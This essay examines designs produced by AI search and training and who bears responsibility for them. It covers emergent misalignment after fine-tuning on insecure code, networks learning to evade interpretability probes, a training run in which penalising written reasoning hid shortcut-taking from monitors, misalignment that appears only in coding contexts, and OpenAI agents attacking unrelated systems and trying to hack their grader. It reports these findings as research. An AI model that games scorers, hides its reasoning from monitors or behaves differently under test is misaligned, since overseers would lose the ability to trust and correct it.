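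A test that can be gamed is weaker evidence that a design works. If a hand-made controller passes a test that its designer never saw, it most likely does the job. If an optimiser has worked on the same test for thousands of rounds, its controller may do the job or may exploit a gap in the test, and the score is the same either way. KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written code for graphics processors, accepts a program if its outputs are correct on a handful of random inputs. In one matrix multiplication task, all the test matrices are the same size, so a program could pass and still fail on every other size, much as the 26-instruction routine sorts zeros and ones but not 4, 3, 2, 1.

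Engineers can withhold some tests from the search, hide the scoring program, and prove whatever properties they can. These methods help only with faults that somebody thought to test for or write into a rule. Knowing how the design works helps engineers find other faults.

### Recovering the reasons afterwards

People later worked out why AlphaDev's routines work. In the routine for three numbers, one step has to find the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, so the routine only needs to take the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues explained this saving themselves. *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (2024) then showed that all of AlphaDev's improved sorting networks follow one general pattern, and gave conditions under which a programmer can safely remove instructions. The paper also used the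 pattern to improve the best-known routines for up to 128 inputs, while AlphaDev had stopped at eight.

The explanation led to new designs that work, which is good evidence that it is correct. This also supports Flint's side of his disagreement with Christiano. AlphaDev kept these instructions because they scored well, and the reasons they work were found afterwards, but an engineer can now use those reasons as if a person had designed the routine. However, the routine for five numbers has only 42 instructions, each with a documented effect, while a large neural network has billions of weights with no documented effects.

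*Interpretability* research tries to find out what the parts of a trained network do. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes using interpretability earlier, during training, to control what a network learns. The company compares ordinary training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

Goodfire gives the example of a language model that trains on mathematics written in pirate speech, and gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. The company uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into components, and describes each component in words. It can then see which components a piece of training text would strengthen. In this example, they included mathematics, pirate speech, encouraging language, and phrases beginning with "So". An engineer, or another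 AI system with written instructions, could keep the mathematics and reject the rest.

If this works reliably, the engineer would have a reason for each change that training was allowed to make, which is more than a training record provides. The engineer would still lack a full design rationale, because knowing that training strengthened "mathematics" doesn't explain how the network does a sum. Goodfire acknowledges that its current methods mostly shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits, and that the descriptions can go out of date as the network changes during training.

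Training may also defeat the tools. According to Goodfire, blocking the pirate component directly doesn't work because the network learns to represent the same thing another way. Similarly, researchers can build a *probe*, a small detector that checks a network's internal activity for signs of an unwanted behaviour, and then train the network to lower the probe's score. But the network may learn to do this while keeping the behaviour.

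Goodfire reports a way round this problem in its work on reducing false statements by language models. It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training couldn't alter, and used the result as a reward. The company says false statements became less common over billions of tokens (word fragments) of training, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is encouraging, but it is a company's account of its own method, tested on one kind of behaviour. Goodfire says only that training has not got round such methods in its experiments so far.

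Another objection is that interpretability can't serve as an independent check on a model if developers have already used it in training. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another, which would help if the two sets make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about programs written separately to back each other up. They argued that experiments can't show that such programs fail independently at the level of reliability aviation needs. Goodfire notes that many current interpretability tools treat each concept as a straight direction in the network's activity, although some of the structure is curved. Two techniques that share this simplification could both miss the same behaviour.

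## Is fine-tuning an AI model tuning or making a new one?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one job. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few thousand of its own support conversations. This resembles tuning in the ordinary sense, such as adjusting a carburettor, because the model keeps its structure and most of its abilities. But nobody picks the new weights. An optimiser adjusts them to make the example answers more probable, so fine-tuning is a search that starts from somebody else's result.

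Developers can let the optimiser change every weight, or they can freeze the weights and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, the smallest adapter is one column and one row of 5,120 numbers each, so developers train 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million. Such a small change might seem likely to have a small effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says people expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how the model does that task "and little else".

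### What 6,000 examples of insecure code did

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that this expectation can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with code containing security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that anyone can download.

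To count harmful answers, Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, by this measure, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

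Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same kind of insecure code, except that users asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in both cases, so it depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself.

An aviation authority can approve a jet engine's software for every permitted pressure map, but nobody has a comparable argument for approving a model for every permitted set of 6,000 fine-tuning examples. Here, two sets with nearly the same code produced models that behaved very differently.

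Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models, using the original datasets and the eight selected questions. They report average alignment scores, where 100 is best:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
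| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did the most damage to every model, though training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models. None of the four models got detectably worse on a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects after training on insecure code. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model was still capable would have missed the change.

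Other harmful data has a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sports. On 168 questions outside the subject of their training, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

Some results don't replicate. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the "educational" version, the control that had nearly removed the effect in the original experiment. Evidence is also mixed on whether models that learn to cheat on their training tasks become misaligned more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes severe misalignment in some tests, but not consistently. *Reward hacking without egregious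 misalignment* reports that two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned many ways to cheat without becoming severely misaligned.

The effect is well established, but its size in any particular model is not, since the percentages depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight models and thirteen datasets with one procedure, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. They excluded items about the subject of the fine-tuning. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained matching models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could still misbehave in quite different ways, so a buyer cannot learn much from a single percentage about what to watch for.

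### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The score used in fine-tuning depends only on the examples, so answers about money or dictators don't affect it, just as spilled beakers don't affect the score of a cart that has to stop on a mark. This explains why training didn't prevent the harmful answers, but not why it produced them.

Nadaf describes two kinds of explanation for why the behaviour spreads. In one, the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of author would write them. Someone who gives out flawed code without saying so is probably untrustworthy in general, so the model shifts towards an untrustworthy character on every subject. In the other, the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

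A good deal of evidence suggests that characters are involved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a component of a model's internal activity that can push the original model towards misalignment. The training documents that activate this component most strongly contain quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for such components in four models. Strengthening individual components in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates back to near normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these components, they found stories about villains and domination.

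Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so this is not yet a usable remedy.

Costa and Vicente think that training on insecure code also weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to fill in questionnaires while playing a hundred different characters. After the training, the models gave more extreme answers, and the same character answered the same question less consistently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations built on "subjectively defined" manipulations of a model's internals. These disagreements are hard to settle because, as Domingues and colleagues point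 out, researchers have supported each explanation with a different combination of models, data and training methods.

If the character explanation is right, the original developer and the fine-tuner both contributed to the result. The developer trained the model on text full of villains, and the fine-tuner supplied examples that made one of them more prominent. Bosch and Volkswagen divided their work similarly, with Bosch writing the functions and Volkswagen choosing the values, but here neither party needs to have known what it was doing.

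Diluting the bad examples with good ones, an obvious precaution, can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned in the standard test at every mixture. But when instructions at the start of the conversation set up a coding context, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. Volkswagen's engines also ran cleanly under test conditions, but there people wrote the rule that recognised the test, whereas here the condition arose from training without anyone asking for it.

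For verification, a fine-tuned model is a new design. Tests of the original model are useful for deciding what to check, but they can't replace tests of the modified model, including tests in settings that resemble its training data.

### A penalty applied in the wrong place

Developers who adjust a model's objective can also change the model in ways they didn't intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means gaming the score instead of doing the task, as OpenAI's o3 did in METR's tests.

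Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning could have mistaken the drop in openly discussed shortcuts for an improvement. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating also became 26% more common during the run. If those features track actual cheating, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

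The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has also made this mistake, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT", or chain of thought, is the written reasoning).

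The accident changed one term in an objective, which looks about as small as raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but it damaged both the model's behaviour and the means of checking the model.

### Who becomes the provider of a modified model?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, which is usually the company that develops it and releases it in the EU under its own name. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might become the provider of the result, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models.

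The Commission uses computation as an indicator of such a change. It presumes that a modifier has become a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 when it doesn't.

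The rule does not apply to the original provider's own work. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the first large training run, before or after release, as part of that model's lifecycle. If OpenAI itself had trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it would still legally be the same model, however differently it behaved. OpenAI would have to keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model had systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

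Many customers fine-tune a model through the provider's online service, so they choose the training examples but never hold the weights. The Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the provider has modified the model, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### How far below the threshold

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training computation:

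operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose a model with 32 billion weights, like the Qwen model that Betley and colleagues used, was trained on 18 trillion tokens (word fragments). One pass of fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would add 3 million tokens of training.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | about 3.5 × 10^24 |
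| Threshold | one third of that | about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 32 billion × 3 million | about 5.8 × 10^17 |

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of two million. A company would need 12 billion examples of this length to reach it. Even under the lower fallback figure, a third of 10^23, the fine-tuning would be about 58,000 times too small.

The obvious criticism is that the amount of computation doesn't track changes in behaviour. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the test only compares how much text the model trained on, regardless of what the text contains. Secure and insecure code of the same length take the same amount of computation to train on, yet GPT-4.1 scored 93.6 for alignment after training on secure code and 41.9 after training on insecure code.

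The European Commission concedes that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose the measure because providers can estimate it fairly easily from the model's size and the amount of data. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

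The threshold is deliberately high because the European Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, as it explains in its published answers to common questions. Developers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data. Anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk by modifying it must also assess and reduce that risk.

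These reasons are good ones for documentation and copyright, since a company that adds 6,000 examples has little to document, but they are weaker for safety. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should be responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, but emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it. Prediction may improve. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

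A regulator could instead test how much the model's behaviour has changed, but the results would depend on the choice of questions and judges. A company would also learn whether it was a provider only after training, whereas with a computation threshold it can work this out beforehand.

Even under a behavioural test, someone who fine-tuned a model on insecure code might not count as its provider. The Commission's underlying criterion is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The models that Costa and Vicente trained on insecure code had about as much knowledge as before, so the argument for treating whoever fine-tuned them as the provider would probably have to be based on systemic risk.

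### Models, systems and dates

The computation threshold applies only to models. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. One of these rules covers anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it can apply even to a company that stays below the threshold. A company can also fine-tune a model too lightly to become the model's provider and still be the provider of the system it builds around the model, with a provider's duties. The guidelines also don't apply to liability law, which has its own concept of substantial modification.

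The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

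## What changes when AI systems invent the methods themselves?

A company that fine-tunes a model chooses the examples, but people wrote the procedure that adjusts the weights. A search can produce that procedure too. On the cart, engineers would then be looking for a *method* of making controllers. Each candidate would be a short program that receives a simulated cart and returns a controller for it. The search repeats four steps:

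1. Pick a promising program from those tried so far.
2. Change it, for example by adding a line or replacing a sum with a product.
3. Run the new program on 20 simulated carts with different loads, and score it by how close its controllers bring the carts to their marks.
4. Add the program to the collection if it scores well, and drop weaker ones.

Scoring the programs takes most of the computation. If each program may try 500 controllers on each of the 20 carts, and each trial simulates ten seconds of driving, scoring one program takes 100,000 simulated seconds, or about 28 hours. Scoring ten thousand programs takes about 32 years of simulated driving, so the search is practical only if the simulation runs much faster than real time.

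A method is also harder to verify than a controller, because engineers will use it on carts that nobody has tested. They can avoid relying on the method by checking every controller it produces, much as an aircraft company can verify a parameter file instead of qualifying the tool that filled it.

### From random changes to language models

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an early automated search for machine-learning algorithms. The search started from empty programs, changed them at random and periodically selected the best. On practice problems, the programs evolved into neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard way to train a network's weights.

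The experimenters also started some searches from an existing algorithm, and the changes that survived then depended on the task. When a network tended to memorise its examples, the search produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When training had to be fast, the programs came to take smaller steps as training went on. People had already invented all these techniques, so the experiment showed that random changes could rediscover good methods, at least on small problems.

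AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, replaces the random changes with suggestions from a language model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an *evaluator*, the program that scores candidates. The system puts earlier programs from its collection into a prompt, and the language model proposes changes. The evaluator ranks the results by score, and the system adds only the best correct programs to the collection. The system can evolve several groups separately or keep the best program of each length, so that the candidates don't become too alike.

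Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method for this case, which dates from 1969. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations in Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and it found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Anyone can check the multiplication method by working through the algebra, so it matters little that an AI found it, as with AlphaDev's sorting routines. The scheduling rule has no such proof, and its performance depends on future jobs resembling the ones Google tested it on.

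Other developers can now run such searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

An engineer can read the code that AlphaEvolve returns, but the method in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is itself a neural network. People normally write a formula for how a reinforcement learning agent should change after it sees what its actions earned. The team instead had a network calculate the changes, trained many agents with it, and kept adjusting the network so that the agents earned more reward.

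One version, which they called Disco57, scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari video games, higher than earlier rules that people had designed, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the research. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on three benchmarks outside its training, and a version trained on more varied environments did better.

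Oh and colleagues then studied what the network had learned to predict, and found that some predictions anticipate large rewards and others how varied the agent's choices will be. This is part of a design rationale, but it doesn't explain why the rule makes a particular change to a particular agent. If engineers trained the cart's network with such a rule, nobody could fully explain the weights or the procedure that set them.

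### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies use AI agents throughout their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

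These figures measure quantity, but an agent can write a lot of code to carry out someone else's idea. Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to measuring whether AI systems can invent methods. In one, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was.

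In the other experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97%.

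The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers did. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the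 estimate.

### The decisions that remain

People still decide what a search is for, and this can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead to valid solutions. The beakers on the cart are one such constraint, which engineers might notice only after the search returned a method whose controllers all brake hard.

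People also decide what a candidate may contain. For one experiment, the AutoML-Zero team allowed more kinds of operations so that the search would be less biased towards known algorithms. AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language, so the evaluator has to rule out most of what people don't want.

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up very little of what the company's agents write. Over six months in 2026, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

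How to score results is the decision that companies are now starting to share with AI. In Anthropic's experiment on supervision, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. But when Anthropic measures how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks, another copy of Claude judges the results, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for a similar purpose.

Suppose an AI system writes both the cart's method and its tests from the instruction "stop within a centimetre of the mark in two seconds". The tests can be correct and still not cover the beakers on the cart, because the instruction doesn't mention them. A human tester might have seen the beakers. Because the same system wrote the method and the tests, it may well have misunderstood the instruction in the same way both times, and a perfect score would then show only that the method and the tests agree.

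Anthropic checked whether its AI judge was biased towards other copies of Claude. Researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken a wrong turn in their research, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64% of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't simply favour other copies of Claude, but it could still miss errors that all the copies make.

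Anthropic also has Claude review changes to its code, partly because human reviewers can't keep up. The company estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The review is useful as an extra check on code written by skilled engineers, but it would have missed the rest of those bugs.

Agents can also attack a scorer they didn't write. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI.

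### A 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of its most advanced) to improve the capabilities of later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a legal speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models improve the next generation of models.

Amodei's argument starts from the difficulty of defining which uses of AI in AI development to restrict. Companies have used models for years to speed up calculations and filter data, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor might do the same. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period separates the two cases without anyone having to classify each use of AI. Amodei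 says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026).

Amodei recommends that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long. He calls Anthropic's wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likes the idea but wants a longer wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's estimates of how far each wait would push back two milestones:

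| Length of the wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the company keeps to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects making the risk very small to take many years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risks very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without argument.

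A wait is easy to audit if everyone agrees on when a new model begins. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would have to judge whether an improved model starts a new wait. In its estimates for the longer wait, the group generously assumes that every small improvement does.

Researchers can also continue working on other models while one is restricted. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that decline.

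The fourteen-day wait gives people time to examine a model before it helps to design another, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it.

### Credit for inventions and blame for harm

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor on two American patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that an inventor must be human, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court didn't decide whether people can patent what they invent with the help of AI.

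The US Patent Office addressed that question in its November 2025 guidance. It treats AI as a tool and applies the usual test of whether a person *conceived* the invention, meaning they had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. If the search on the cart returns a braking formula that nobody expected, the formula may have no inventor in law, because the engineer who wrote the scorer had a goal in mind but not the formula.

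Mathematicians have no such statute and disagree about authorship. When OpenAI's researchers solved the Erdős unit distance problem with AI, their technical paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, argued it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Anthropic instead lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

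Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. Others declined to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration as a political position rather than as a consequence of the concept of an author. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would prefer the profession to care less about who was first and more about who understands.

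Having nobody to credit for an invention is a smaller problem than having nobody to hold liable for an injury. If nobody conceived the braking formula, the patent office can refuse a patent, and the main consequence is that anybody may copy the formula. But if the formula leads to a broken finger, and courts award compensation only when they can identify the person who conceived the design, the injured technician gets nothing.

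The two rules also concern different acts. Inventorship depends on who had the idea, but people can be responsible for harm without having thought of the formula. The engineer may be responsible for forgetting about people on the rail when writing the scorer, or a manager for deciding to release the cart without trials.

Anthropic already separates authorship from responsibility. It credits Claude as an author, but Amodei, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, wants AI companies to be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

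Academic publishing ties credit to responsibility. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for a paper. By that reasoning, OpenAI is a more plausible author than Claude, since a company can issue a correction and be held liable for its mistakes.

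## Who is morally and professionally responsible for a design no person wrote?

A company can correct a mistake or pay compensation, but that doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Suppose again that the cart with the trained network breaks a technician's finger, and that every engineer involved followed the company's procedures. Some philosophers think nobody is to blame in such a case, and that cases like it will become common.

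### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally, he argues, a machine's manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines upset this division:

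1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control its particular behaviours, because the machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change during use.
3. The operator can't do so either, because no manual can list what the machine will do.
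4. Nobody else had more control than these two.
5. So, for some of the harm these machines cause, it isn't fair to blame anybody.

Matthias calls these cases the *responsibility gap*. In one of his examples, an imaginary version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, adjusts its walk to improve its performance. It learns to gallop, which saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Society could avoid such cases by giving up learning machines, but Matthias thinks people won't accept that, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis.

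He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although someone can have one without the other. A law can make a company pay even when it is not at fault, and California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but neither rule establishes who deserves blame.

### Losing control by degrees

Matthias describes a sequence of programming techniques in which the programmer gradually turns from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

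| Technique | What the programmer gives up | What the programmer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Nothing | Explain and correct every statement |
| Expert systems, which apply written rules | Control over the order in which the program uses the rules | Read and correct any rule |
| Neural networks | A readable record of what the program has learned | Choose the network's structure, inputs and outputs, and test the result |
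| Reinforcement learning during use | A finished version to test | Sometimes prove that performance will eventually approach an optimum |
| Genetic programming, which evolves programs | Authorship of the program itself | Choose how to score candidates |
| Autonomous agents | Being there when something goes wrong | Investigate later |

The first two rows are tuning, because a person can inspect each value and knows what it is for. Design by search begins in the third row, where the person no longer knows what each value is for.

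However, the sequence combines two kinds of loss, since in some systems nobody wrote the design and in others the design also keeps changing after delivery. The trained cart involves only the first kind. Its weights stay fixed, so an engineer can feed the readings from the accident into the same network and get the same speed command. Anyone with the network could have examined that case before the accident, although nobody did.

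Matthias's sequence also doesn't rank techniques by how well people can understand the results. It puts genetic programming after neural networks, yet the 59-line landing program that Guo and colleagues evolved is much easier to read than a trained network.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A builder who leaves a hole uncovered in a pavement doesn't know who will fall in or when, but still deserves blame. Likewise, the cart's engineers didn't have to predict this particular injury to deserve blame. They knew that the objective measured only distance from the mark and motor effort, so nothing in the training penalized the network for hitting a hand.

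In a footnote, Matthias rejects statistical foresight as an answer because, even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a given elevator could still make errors. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without being certain of the result. If the engineers' only evidence is 300 runs without a failure, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible, which would mean two failures a day at 200 trips a day. Anyone who releases the cart near people on that evidence has foreseen enough to be blamed.

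This reply doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody expected. For example, the researchers who first fine-tuned a model on insecure code had no particular reason to think it would recommend violence.

It also doesn't settle how small a risk must be before taking it is blameless. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses the view of Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, as long as it lowers both the total risk and the risk to each person involved, and the tolerated failure rate is as low as technology allows.

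Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they think that appealing to reasonable care comes close to begging the question, because people disagree about what counts as reasonable care for AI. Bridge builders have long practice in defining it for their work. ED-324, the aviation industry's attempt to define it for trained components, was still a draft in October 2026.

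### Choosing an unpredictable method

Engineers who can't control each thing a network does can still decide whether to use one. Similarly, a drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but did control the drinking.

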